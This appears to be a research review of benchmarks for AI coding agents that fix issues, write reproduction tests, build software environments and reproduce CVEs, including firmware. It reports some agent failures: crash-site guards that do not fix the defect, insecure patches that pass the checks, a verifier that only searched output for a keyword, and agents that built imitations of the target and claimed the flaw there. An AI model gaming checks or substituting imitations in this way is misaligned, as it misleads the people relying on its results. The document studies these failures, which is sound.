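The newer models in the last three rows rarely broke behaviour that the tests cover. The comparison with the older models is rough, because the newer ones faced 920 tasks and the older ones 615. Agents could also retry after failing a stage, which SWE-bench does not allow.

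Shi and colleagues found that many successful patches fixed the same root cause as the developers' patch but in a different place. Grading by similarity to the developers' patch would have rejected most of these. A small fraction of the successful patches only added a guard where the sanitizer had reported the crash and did not fix the underlying defect. For example, if an earlier function miscalculates a length, a guard at the later copy stops the known crash, but any other code that uses the length still gets the wrong value. Shi and colleagues count such patches as successes because their grading relies on running the program.

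A patch can also pass every available check and remain insecure. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) looked for such silent failures in Python repairs by six scaffolds, each run with six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 3,684 runs that produced a valid change, 3,175 passed the checks on syntax and function. Automated security checks flagged 331 of those, and manual review confirmed 95 as silent failures.

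The 95 cases are 3% of the patches that passed, but the true share may be higher because nobody manually reviewed the patches that the security checks had not flagged. Some tasks also had no tests, so their functional checks were weak. The 95 cases come from only 19 of the 150 tasks, and one task accounts for 16 of them.

In 73 cases, the vulnerable code was already in the file and the agent failed to remove it, while in 19 the agent introduced it. Bai and colleagues used a language model and the history of each file to find where the repair first went wrong. In 51 cases, the agent had overlooked a security requirement. In 37, it had chosen an inadequate defence, such as a weak form of encryption chosen two turns before it wrote any code. The error began with the code change in only five cases, and two remained undetermined.

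A separate reviewer did not reliably catch these mistakes. The AG2 scaffold has an agent assigned to review security, but in 28 of AG2's 32 silent failures, that agent's recorded checks were absent or too general.

The figure of five probably understates how often agents make mistakes in writing secure code. Bai and colleagues attribute each case to its earliest possible origin, and to the code change only if no other explanation fits. All five cases came from Aider, whose records contain a single message and so have no earlier turn that could be the origin. Patches with more obvious coding errors may also have failed the functional checks, which would have kept them out of the sample.

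## Is a test that reproduces an issue the same as a proof of concept?

An agent can start on an issue by reproducing the bug. A test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code is called a reproduction test, and it closely resembles a proof of concept. SWE-bench scores only the final patch, so an agent can skip this step.

### How often agents try to reproduce the issue

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the test files that six models wrote while working on SWE-bench Verified. (A different team disguised the benchmark's repositories.) All six used mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold whose instructions recommend testing edge cases but leave the rest to the model.

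| Model | Issues for which it wrote a test file | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that wrote test files most often resolved the fewest issues, while GPT-5.2 resolved almost as many as the leaders and almost never wrote a test file. However, the count covers only files whose names mark them as tests, so it would miss a bug reproduced with a one-line command or a script called reproduce.py. It also includes files written at any point in the run. The first test file appeared about 40% of the way through on average, so some may have checked a fix rather than reproduced the bug.

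Changing the instructions about writing tests made little difference to how many issues the models resolved. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it wrote them on another 93.2% of the issues but still resolved 359 of the 500. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it resolved 13 fewer issues and used about half as many input tokens. That drop could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true drop of up to 6.4 percentage points.

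Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, counted more broadly, including any new Python file that SWE-agent ran. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both now old, SWE-agent wrote such a script for 82% to 93% of the issues it patched. Agentless, whose fixed sequence includes a reproduction step, did so for 98% to 99%. But according to the agents' own logs, the scripts triggered the bug in only 41% to 57% of cases, so the existence of a script is weak evidence that an agent reproduced the issue.

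Agents write some of these scripts because they are instructed to. SWE-agent's instructions, for example, include reproducing the error with a script before editing, as Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) point out in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. They studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents and found that agents that used a larger share of their steps to run tests and scripts tended to resolve more issues (correlation 0.50). This doesn't show that reproducing the bug helps, because their measure includes checks made after the edit, and stronger models may test more. One agent also resolved 78% of the issues while using only 0.1% of its steps for such checks.

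There is less evidence about the newest models. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs, including some by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a scaffold and had nearly equal success rates. The agents in every pair differed clearly in how many actions they took, how much they explored or how often they ran tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8 actions per issue, compared with 24.4 for GPT-5.4. But the counts do not separate reproducing a bug from checking a fix, so they can't show whether newer models still reproduce bugs before fixing them.

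### When a good reproduction leads to a bad fix

An agent can reproduce a bug and still misunderstand it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a Django issue that SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced. SWE-agent then tried to change how Django creates the affected classes, and OpenHands tried to change database queries. The fix that worked came from a third agent and mainly changed how the values convert to text.

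*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better reproduction tests lead to better patches. On 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 resolved 74. The researchers then replaced the agent's own reproduction step with each of three specialised test generators in turn, and it resolved 71, 71 and 73. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a gain.

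A valid test may not help if it covers only part of the issue. In one case, Django's admin pages displayed Chinese characters in some fields as codes, both on the editing form and on a read-only page. The generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the other page broken.

That test did reproduce the bug, which is all a PoC would need to do. But to fix the bug, the agent needed a test for each behaviour the issue described. Guo and colleagues built a system, SWE-Doctor, that writes several tests per issue and runs them under a debugger. It resolved an average of 59.4% of SWE-bench Pro issues across five models, at least eight percentage points more than either of two simpler agents.

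### Benchmarks that score the test alone

SWT-bench reuses the issues from SWE-bench but asks the agent for a test instead of a patch. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives its size as 433 instances from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from SWE-bench Lite, after removing those without a suitable test written by the developers. TDD-Bench-Verified uses the same task but filters the issues more strictly. SWT-bench may run whole test files, while TDD-Bench-Verified focuses on the tests relevant to the issue.

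In both benchmarks, the agent gets the issue and the old code but not the fix. If C is the old code, p* the developers' patch and t the agent's test, then

t succeeds ⇔ t fails on C and t passes on apply(C, p*)

CyberGym's rule has the same form, with a crash in place of a failed test. If D(a, program) means that running a on the program reveals a fault, then both rules become

a succeeds ⇔ D(a, old version) and not D(a, fixed version)

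The important difference is who supplies the check for the fault. In CyberGym, the agent supplies only the input, and the sanitizer determines what counts as a fault. In SWT-bench, the agent writes both the input and the check. The check is usually an assertion, a line of code that makes the test fail if a result is not as expected.

In both tasks, the agent can run its work only on the version before the fix. A test can fail on that version for a reason unrelated to the issue, such as a wrong file name or a wrong expected result, and it will then still fail after the fix. A proof of concept can also crash the program through the wrong flaw, but a typo in an input file will not by itself produce a sanitizer report.

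Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, measured how often tests fail for the wrong reason. Their benchmark has 1,963 instances in eight programming languages, and they tested agents on 340 of them. They also require that none of the tests fail after the fix. Two of the strongest models got this far:

| Condition met | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|
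| A test fails on the old code | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| A test fails on the old code and passes after the fix | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| The same, and no test fails after the fix | 65.3% | 56.5% |

Both models could usually produce a test that failed before the fix. Claude Opus 5 lost 9.7 points because none of its failing tests passed after the fix, and another 14.1 because at least one test still failed after the fix. CyberGym has no equivalent of the second loss because it judges a single input file. In one case from Catch2, a testing tool for C++, all four of the agent's new tests behaved correctly, but they changed the combined output of many tests. An existing test compares that output with a saved copy, so it failed.

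Reaching the right code was not enough to reproduce an issue either. In the instances where Claude Opus 5 failed, its tests still ran an average of 37% of the lines the developers had changed. An agent writing a PoC can likewise reach a fault without triggering it.

### Reproduction tests for Java

Most of this research used Python until 2026. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues built TDD-Bench-Java from 250 issues in popular open-source projects (*Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, 2026). Java needs a separate compilation step, and a test that refers to a class that doesn't exist yet will not compile. They count this as a failure on the old code, since the test may compile and pass once the developers' patch adds the class. Such a failure could never count as a PoC in a sanitizer-based check, because the program does not run.

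The e-Otter++ system first picks out the relevant functions and writes a test. It runs the test on the old code and asks a language model whether the test failed for the reason described in the issue. If not, it revises the test up to ten times. It does this for six versions of the issue text, then chooses one of the six resulting tests.

| Stage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One test, without running it | 30.4% | 26.0% |
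| One test, revised after running it | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| The test chosen from six | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| At least one of the six was valid | 54.8% | 54.8% |

Running the test on the old code helped both models considerably. The gap between the last two rows comes from the models having to choose a test without the fixed code. When only some of the six tests were valid, Claude chose a valid one 64% of the time and GPT-5.2 74% of the time.

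Newer models do not clearly do better on Java. These are some of the success rates that Kusama and colleagues report:

| Model and scaffold | Python | Java | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 82.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 67.5% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MSWE-agent | 47.5% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |

The 55.0% is the best Java result of the 12 combinations tested. The percentages imply 40 instances for each of these languages, so 55.0% is only two issues more than the 50.0% in the rows above. The Java scores can't be compared directly with those of e-Otter++ because the issues and the rules differ. But the Python results alone would clearly overstate how well Claude Opus 5 performs.

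Public issues may also be unusually easy. An earlier stage of the same system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced valid tests for only 4% of 150 issues from a private IBM project. The rate rose to 20% when Ahmed and colleagues gave the system the names of classes and functions that the developers' patch would add. Most of these issues were feature requests, which have no counterpart in vulnerability reproduction. Given the same names, the system succeeded on 11 of the 24 bug reports, about the same rate as on public ones.

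### Direct calls and expected results

A reproduction test can call an internal function directly. In the invented picture format from earlier, a test could pass 17 colours straight to the function that copies them, without a signature, a checksum or any other part of a valid file. A CyberGym PoC for the same flaw has to be a complete file, because the harness accepts nothing else. Wang and colleagues draw this contrast with SWT-bench, noting that a PoC has to reach the vulnerability from the program's entry point.

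Calling the copying function directly makes the test weaker evidence of a security problem. Another function might reject every file with more than 16 colours before it reaches the copying function. The direct call would still overflow the table, but no attacker could cause the overflow with a file.

Some reproduction tests also require this work. An issue for Day.js, a JavaScript date library, gave an exact date and the wrong result it produced. To reproduce the bug, a test also had to control the current time and enable the relevant plugins. The agent had to work out these conditions from the code, much as it would have to work out the state a program needs before a PoC can trigger a flaw.

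An agent writing a test that reproduces an issue usually has to state the correct result. One prompt in *DPIAgent* (2026) reads: "Your reproduction test is the specification of correct behavior." An agent writing a CyberGym PoC doesn't need to know what the program should have done with the file.

The correct result may not be obvious even to the person who reported the bug. In an issue for jackson-core, a Java library, a method that should return stored text first returned nothing for empty text and later returned an empty array. The reporter did not know which was right. The test generated by e-Otter++ creates the internal object, calls the method twice and checks that both calls return the same array object. The developers' test checks only that the array is empty. Both tests pass after the developers' fix, but the generated test would fail on another reasonable fix that returned a new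 empty array each time.

AssertFlip, one of the generators that Guo and colleagues tried, first writes a test that passes on the faulty code because it asserts the wrong result. It then reverses the assertion to require the right result. The first version is close to a PoC because it shows the fault without requiring a correct result. The reversal adds that requirement, which a PoC lacks.

The two tasks are therefore most alike when the bug is a crash. In the sympy issue about kernS, a test could reproduce the bug just by passing the reported expression to the function, since the error alone would make the test fail.

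### A flaw in sqlparse

CVE-2024-4340, the flaw in the Python library sqlparse, is close to this simple case. Passing a very deeply nested list to sqlparse.parse makes the library call its own functions, one level at a time, until Python raises a RecursionError. An attacker could use this to stop a service that parses SQL from its users.

CVE-GENIE normally took its PoC from the security advisory. In the run where Ullah and colleagues withheld the advisory, it used the regression test in the developers' patch instead. That test, written to catch the bug if it came back, already called the right function with the right kind of input, so CVE-GENIE needed little more than a short script around the same call. Given only the CVE description, it found a different input, a query with deeply nested parentheses.

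CVE-GENIE writes a separate verifier to check whether the script succeeded. Its first verifier only searched the output for the word "RecursionError", which a script could print without triggering the error. After criticism from another agent, CVE-GENIE wrote a stricter one that checks that the installed version is vulnerable and that the error came from sqlparse's own code.

Together, the script and the verifier are almost a reproduction test, except that the verifier reports success when the error occurs and a test would report failure.

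| | Reproduction test | CyberGym PoC | CVE-GENIE's script and verifier for sqlparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the input enters | Any function the agent can call | The harness | The library's public function |
| Sign of the fault | A failed assertion or an error | A sanitizer crash | A RecursionError from sqlparse |
| Who writes the check | The agent | The benchmark's builders | The agent |
| How the fixed version is used | The test must pass on it | The input must not crash it | The verifier only rejects its version number |

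For a library like sqlparse, a test that calls a function directly is still realistic, because other programs use the library by calling the same function. A regression test also has to check the behaviour expected after the fix, for example that the library rejects the input with an ordinary error, but this is a small addition here. If the flaw were in a website that used sqlparse, the PoC might need a login and a request that carried the nested list to the library, and it would differ much more from the regression test.

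### Are flaws in libraries easier to reproduce?

If direct function calls make reproduction easier, CVE-GENIE should do best on libraries. Its results on 841 CVEs fit this prediction:

| Type of project | CVEs reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries and frameworks | 163 of 224 | 72.8% |
| AI and machine-learning platforms | 22 of 38 | 57.9% |
| Command-line tools | 18 of 37 | 48.6% |
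| Web applications | 171 of 383 | 44.6% |
| Desktop applications | 6 of 34 | 17.6% |

The 78% that Ullah and colleagues give for libraries in their text is the share of library projects, not of CVEs. The gap between libraries and web applications is too large to be due to chance. There are few desktop applications, but even a generous estimate of their true rate, about 34%, is less than half the rate for libraries.

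Libraries are also much easier to install. CVE-GENIE set up the vulnerable version of sqlparse with one command to Python's package manager. A web application may need a database, several other services and the right configuration before anyone can attack it. CVE-GENIE did not get past this stage for any of the CVEs in Discourse, a program for running online forums, because the installation instructions were on an external site that its agents could not open. In repeated runs on a smaller set of CVEs, most of the variation in success came from setting up the software.

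CVE-GENIE is also at a disadvantage with desktop applications because it can use only a command line. It can't click a button or open a menu, even if that is all it takes to trigger a flaw. Desktop applications also have different types of flaws from other software, and CVE-GENIE struggled with their memory errors.

Installation is probably only part of the explanation. Among runs that exceeded their cost limit, about 41% got stuck while building the project and 59% while writing the exploit. Most runs that exceeded a cost or time limit involved web applications whose flaw or setup was poorly documented. One could separate the two explanations by giving an agent working installations of both libraries and web applications and comparing how often it reproduces the flaws in each.

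## What changes when the agent must build the software itself?

CyberGym gives its agent a program that already runs, and SWE-bench gives its agent a container with the right libraries. Neither benchmark scores the work of preparing these environments, although an agent working alone would often have to do it first. The work includes getting the right version of the code, installing the libraries it needs, compiling it if necessary and starting any other programs it depends on. Newer benchmarks score this work, but their results differ on how hard it is.

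### What a working build has to do

For issue resolution, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MEnvAgent*, state exactly what counts as a working environment. (This is a different team from the one behind SWE-Doctor.) If C is the code before the fix, p* the developers' patch, T the tests for the issue and S the environment, then

S is valid ⇔ T fails on C in S and T passes on apply(C, p*) in S

The requirement that tests fail before the fix matters in practice. In the best result, the tests passed after the fix on 52.0% of tasks, but they both failed before the fix and passed after it on only 41.1%. In the environments where they passed after the fix but did not fail before it, the tests ran but could not detect the issue.

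A working environment for vulnerability reproduction meets a rule of the same form, with a known PoC in place of the tests. Lee and colleagues checked SEC-bench this way: the PoC had to trigger the sanitizer before the patch and not after it. But the two tasks need different things from the environment:

| | To reproduce a vulnerability | To resolve an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A version that contains the flaw | The code just before the fix |
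| Installation | A ready-made package may be enough | The program must run from the files that the agent edits |
| Means of detection | Sanitizers for memory errors, or a live service to attack | A test runner that can find and run the project's tests |
| What the agent can check | The version number, and whether the program starts | Whether the project's existing tests pass |

For example, the single command that installed sqlparse for CVE-GENIE would not be enough for someone fixing sqlparse, because Python would keep running the installed copy instead of the edited source code.

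The difference in the last row makes failures harder to interpret in vulnerability reproduction. An agent resolving an issue can run hundreds of existing tests, and if most of them pass, the build is probably sound. An agent writing a proof of concept (PoC) has no input that it knows should crash the program. If its PoC doesn't cause a crash, the fault may be in the PoC or in the build.

The two tasks partly share the build step. Both agents read installation instructions, install libraries and deal with compilation errors, but a build that works for one task may be useless for the other.

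### Building, fixing and testing in one run

In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) added the missing build step to issue resolution. They started with 1,531 instances from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and kept 489. They removed instances that a model could solve without seeing the issue, quick fixes that took less than a day or drew no review comments, and instances whose tests no longer behaved as expected.

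Each instance provides three separate tasks. In the environment task, the agent gets the source code in a container with only an operating system and the programming language, and must install everything else. The implementation task is close to ordinary SWE-bench. In the test-writing task, the agent sees the fixed code, which makes it easier than SWT-bench, where the agent sees only the faulty version. Each instance can also be run as a full cycle, in which the agent gets the issue and the unprepared code and must do all three tasks in one run.

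An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the results. It works as an agent in the same container and gives each part two marks from 0 to 2, one based on reading the work and one based on running it. An instance counts as solved only if it gets full marks (4 out of 4 on a separate task and 12 out of 12 on the full cycle).

The scoring is strict enough that one run counted as unsolved with 11 points out of 12. In that run, on Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks for the environment and the code. It lost the point because its test failed on the old code with a compilation error, and the judge required a failed assertion. Ahmed and colleagues would have accepted that kind of failure in their Java benchmark.

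All six models used the OpenCode scaffold. The fifth column below is the product of the three before it, which is the result to expect if the tasks were independent and combining them made no difference:

| Model | Environment | Implementation | Test writing | Product | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 40.1% | 67.3% | 21.1% | 12.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.0% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 16.7% | 13.5% |
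| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 66.5% | 28.8% | 46.0% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 34.5% | 52.1% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.4% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Building was the task that every model solved most often. No model solved more than 13.5% of the full cycles, and Guan and colleagues present the sharp drop as a sign that agents struggle when one job depends on another. But for four of the six models, most of the drop comes from having to get three things right instead of one, since their full-cycle rates are within about three percentage points of the product of their success rates on the three separate tasks. The expected full-cycle rate is probably higher than that product, because an instance that is hard in one task is often hard in the others, so combining the tasks may reduce success somewhat more than the table suggests.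 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each fell almost nine points short of the product, which is harder to explain by arithmetic alone.

A good deal of the software works despite the low solve rates. On the full cycle, GLM-5.1 earned 81.5% of the available points with a solve rate of 13.5%.

Some scores even rose in the full cycle. Claude's score for running its environments went from 85.0% to 97.6%, and its score for running its code went from 57.2% to 89.7%. Guan and colleagues attribute such gains to agents writing code, running it and fixing what breaks, but differences in marking may also contribute. Their detailed rubric for the separate environment task requires the official tests to pass, while the full-cycle rubric requires only that the environment starts, the packages load and the test runner finds some tests. (The paper's main text describes the lighter check for both, so the size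 of this effect is unclear.) For code, a single failed fail-to-pass test means a zero in the separate task, but the full cycle gives partial credit. The full cycle also uses the agent's own tests, which the judge improves with the help of the official ones if it considers them poor.

### How far to trust the judge

An AI judge can recognize correct work that a fixed script would mark as failed. In several environment tasks for Apache Lucene, a search library, the agent built the project correctly and all 108 tests passed, but the script gave a score of zero because it was written for output from a different build tool. Guan and colleagues had people review 371 disagreements between the judge and the scripts, and the reviewers agreed with the judge in 98.6% of them.

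The reviewers also agreed with the judge on 96.9% of the full-cycle runs they checked. These figures may be too favourable because, at least when they reviewed disagreements, the reviewers read the judge's score and reasoning before deciding.

Using GPT-5.4 as the judge changed the solve rates by less than three percentage points on every task, but the full-cycle rate across the sampled runs was 4.2% instead of 6.3%, a drop of about a third. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

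The judge also receives the developers' patch. Without it, the average mark for code in the full cycle rose by 18.4 points, almost entirely in the part based on reading. Guan and colleagues conclude that the patch helps the judge detect incomplete fixes. The patch could also lead the judge to give lower marks to fixes that differ from the developers', since the rubric rewards agreement with their approach. Guan and colleagues found almost no evidence of this in the separate tasks, where the judge failed at most 0.3% of the submissions that the scripts had passed. But they did not report the same check for the full cycle, where the gap was largest.

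### Does testing help an agent build?

Guan and colleagues also removed one job at a time from the full cycle, and each removal lowered the scores on the other two. Removing test writing noticeably worsened both the environments and the code. A plausible reason is that an agent that never runs a test may not discover a missing library.

This seems to conflict with what Chen, Peng and colleagues found, which was that telling models to write tests, or not to, made little difference to how many issues they resolved. But their agents started with a working environment, so the tests had no installation mistakes to reveal. The two studies also measure success differently, and an average score can fall without any change in whether the main bug is fixed.

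Agents usually succeed at building the environment, but it takes them longer than the implementation. GPT-5.4 took a median of 20.1 minutes on an environment and 4.2 minutes on an implementation, while Claude's medians were 8.2 and 5.7 minutes. Success also depends heavily on the project. Claude solved 95.1% of the environment tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, 85.3% of those from SWE-bench Verified and 66.0% of those from SWE-bench Pro.

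### CVE-GENIE's pipeline

In CVE-GENIE, Ullah and colleagues divided the work of reproducing a vulnerability among several agents. One summarizes the information about the CVE. A second reads the project and plans the build without running anything, a third carries out the plan, and a critic reviews a record of the third agent's actions. Similar developer-critic pairs then write the exploit and the verifier.

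The planning agent exists because installation instructions are often wrong or incomplete. The instructions for one version of Lunary, a web application for monitoring AI systems, gave the wrong location for a configuration file. To show that anyone could delete another Lunary user's data without logging in, CVE-GENIE first had to build the software. This meant installing a database, writing the configuration, installing the application's packages, running the scripts that create the database tables, and starting the server. The whole reproduction took 20 minutes and cost $1.68.

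Ullah and colleagues first tested the stages on 60 CVEs from 56 projects and checked the results by hand. They compared each build with the official installation instructions, then confirmed that the right version was present or that the server responded. CVE-GENIE built the software for 32 of the 60 CVEs, wrote valid exploits for 16 of those, and produced correct verifiers for 15 of those 16, or 25% of the original 60.

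On the larger set of 841 CVEs, it reproduced 428, or 51%. Part of the increase must come from repeated attempts, since each CVE in the larger set could have up to three runs. The sets also differ in makeup. Two thirds of the 60 CVEs in the smaller set came from the 25 most dangerous categories of weakness, compared with about 55% of the 841. The larger set also has many CVEs from the same projects, so a project that is easy to build can add many successes. Lunary alone accounts for 35 of the 428.

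The building agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, made three mistakes repeatedly. When a project would not install, it wrote a simplified imitation of the project instead. It installed the latest version of a package when it needed the vulnerable one. It also assumed, without checking, that a server had started. It usually corrected small problems after one round with the critic, but the imitations remained after five.

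Ullah and colleagues call the build a "critical bottleneck" mainly because it caused most of the variation between repeated runs. One run failed because the agent had changed a setting that lists where the computer looks for programs, and a fresh attempt worked. The success rates alone, 53% for building and 50% for writing an exploit, come from samples too small to show which is harder.

### Removing parts of CVE-GENIE

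To see which parts mattered, Ullah and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the same 15 CVEs as in their test of missing information:

| Version | CVEs reproduced |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 15 of 15 |
| No agent to plan the build | 13 of 15 |
| No agent to summarize the CVE | 9 of 15 |
| No critics | 8 of 15 |
| No feedback, so each stage gets one attempt | 5 of 15 |
| One agent in place of all the others | 0 of 15 |

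Because of how these CVEs were chosen, CVE-GENIE could already build all 15 projects reliably. On projects that are harder to install, planning the build may make a difference to more than two CVEs in 15.

Removing feedback hurt performance more than any other single change, which fits a task where the first attempt often fails for a minor reason. Without critics, CVE-GENIE also accepted more false reproductions. Ullah and colleagues report a 47% increase, which matches the proportion of CVEs it lost (seven of the 15), so it may have reported success on all 15 and been wrong about seven.

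The last row supports Ullah and colleagues' conclusion, that a language model can't reproduce CVEs from start to finish on its own, less strongly than it appears to. Their single agent also worked without the feedback and the critics, and it had 100 tool calls for the whole job, while each agent in CVE-GENIE had 60. It ran on o3, a model from 2025. Other single agents have since done comparable work, including a few of the firmware reproductions described below.

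### How SEC-bench's agents built the benchmark

The three agents that Lee and colleagues used to create SEC-bench, called the builder, the exploiter and the fixer, also worked in sequence. The builder returned a build script, a list of required libraries and any changes needed to make old code compile. Each agent started only if the one before it succeeded, so the overall success rate is the product of the three:

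0.817 × 0.394 × 0.692 = 0.223

This matches the 200 instances that came out of 898 candidates. The percentages also imply roughly how many cases survived each stage, which makes it possible to set SEC-bench beside CVE-GENIE's first test:

| Stage | CVE-GENIE | SEC-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at the start | 60 | 898 |
| Built | 32 (53.3%) | 734 (81.7%) |
| Working exploit or PoC | 16 (50.0%) | 289 (39.4%) |
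| Last stage | 15 verifiers (93.8%) | 200 patches (69.2%) |
| Overall | 25.0% | 22.3% |

CVE-GENIE and SEC-bench have similar overall success rates, but they differ in the stage at which they lost more cases. CVE-GENIE lost 28 cases while building the software and 16 while writing exploits. SEC-bench lost about 164 while building and 445 while trying to get a PoC.

In SEC-bench, the exploiter could reuse PoCs from bug reports and the fixer could reuse the developers' own changes, so the later percentages do not measure either skill in isolation. The fixer's 69.2% reflects its ability to sort through existing fixes more than its ability to write a new one. In Lee and colleagues' separate tests of coding agents, which had to write the PoC themselves, the best success rate was 18.0%.

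The build percentage is closer to what its name suggests, although the builder also had help. Lee and colleagues adapted configuration files from OSS-Fuzz and supplied a harness for building programs and running PoCs. They attribute the builder's success to documentation that is usually clear and up to date. The builder succeeded on 94.8% of the cases from ImageMagick, an image editor, but on only 28.6% of those from liblouis, a library for translating text into braille.

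Dividing the work among agents helped with building more than with PoCs. On 50 cases, CodeAct, a single agent, built 72% of the programs, and Lee and colleagues' multi-agent system built 90%. Their success rates at the PoC stage were almost the same, at 33.3% and 35.6%.

### When the software comes from a device

Firmware, the software inside devices such as routers and cameras, is much harder to get running. Manufacturers often publish no source code, and the programs need a particular processor and hardware settings that an ordinary computer does not have. An agent has to imitate enough of the device for the programs to run elsewhere, a process called rehosting.

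*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 firmware CVEs. The agent received only the CVE number and had to find the affected product, download the firmware and get the service running before it could trigger the flaw. Five models each had three attempts at every CVE, for 450 runs in all.

The score has six phases:

| Phase | Points |
|---|---|
| Gather information about the flaw | 15 |
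| Download the right firmware | 15 |
| Extract its files | 15 |
| Identify the vulnerable program | 15 |
| Get the real service running | 20 |
| Trigger the flaw | 20 |

These points make up 80% of the total, and the rest are for the quality of the agent's written plan. A language model does the scoring and must cite a file or log line for every point it gives. An agent gets no points in the last two phases if it attacks an imitation of the device.

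Across each model's best attempt at each CVE, the average score was 13.9 out of 15 for gathering information but only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the service running. The models got a service running, or nearly so, in 11 of the 150 combinations of model and CVE, and in eight of those they also triggered the flaw. So far more attempts failed at the build than at the exploit. However, the exploits may have been unusually easy, because He and colleagues chose CVEs with plenty of public information, which the agents could search for.

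| Model | CVEs with the service running | CVEs with the flaw triggered | Runs with complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 70 of 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 77 of 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 55 of 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 80 of 90 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 87 of 90 |

He and colleagues credit GLM-5.2's lead to its persistent search for firmware and its better backup plans. The 81 missing records in the last column, 35 of them from GPT-5.5, are a reason for caution about the ranking. They attribute these gaps to technical failures such as timeouts, but elsewhere they count only 15 technical failures among all 450 runs and do not reconcile the two numbers.

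Of the 16 successful runs, six were on a device with the same type of processor as the test computer, and the other ten used an emulator, a program that imitates another machine. These results contradict the claim in the paper's conclusion that agents succeeded only on devices with the same type of processor.

### Imitations in place of the real target

In 204 of the 450 runs (45.3%), the agent built an imitation of the target, such as a small Python server with the same mistake, and demonstrated the flaw there. This can show how a type of flaw works, but it cannot show that the real product has the flaw, because the agent wrote the flaw into the imitation.

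Agents often wrote imitations of the software without trying to get the original. For a flaw in Xiaomi devices, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable and wrote an imitation without attempting a download. In the remaining run, it tried Xiaomi's website and found the firmware there. He and colleagues suggest that imitation is tempting for command injection, where an attacker gets a device to run commands of their choice, because a short script can demonstrate the same effect.

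CVE-GENIE's building agent made the same substitution with ordinary software, so the problem isn't unique to firmware. CyberGym prevents it by running every input on its own copy of the program. When the agent builds the target, a crash alone isn't enough evidence, and someone also has to check what crashed.

### Why building looks easy in some tests and hard in others

Building had the highest success rate of any step in SEC-bench and SWE-Cycle, but it held back CVE-GENIE and stopped most attempts in ReproBench. The results follow how much the agent receives at the start:

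| Test | What the agent starts with | Successful builds |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Source code, adapted build files and a harness | 81.7% |
| SWE-Cycle, best model | Source code and the programming language | 78.1% |
| CVE-GENIE, first test | Source code and the CVE's details | 53.3% |
| MEnvAgent, best result | Source code | 41.1% |
| ReproBench, best of three runs | A CVE number | 7.3% |

These tests use different models and define success differently, so their order is only suggestive. Guo and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. Their system can start from an environment that already worked for another version of the same project and change only what is necessary. On a set of Python tasks, reusing environments this way raised the share of environments in which the tests passed from 40.5% to 59.0% and cut the average time by nearly half.

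Ready-made build files probably matter even more in C and C++. Guo and colleagues found that compilation errors, often from complicated build settings, dominated the failures in those languages. SEC-bench consists entirely of C and C++ projects, yet its builder succeeded four times in five, perhaps because the adapted OSS-Fuzz files removed much of the usual difficulty.

Some benchmarks also make building easier through their choice of cases. SWE-Cycle draws on benchmarks whose creators had already made every instance run, and its last filter removed those that had stopped working. SEC-bench kept only flaws with a sanitizer report, so someone had already built the program with a sanitizer. For its larger test, CVE-GENIE required only that the source code be public.

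The type of project also changes what counts as built. Most of SEC-bench's programs read a file and exit, so compiling them is nearly enough. Almost half of the CVEs in CVE-GENIE's larger test are in web applications, which take much more setup.

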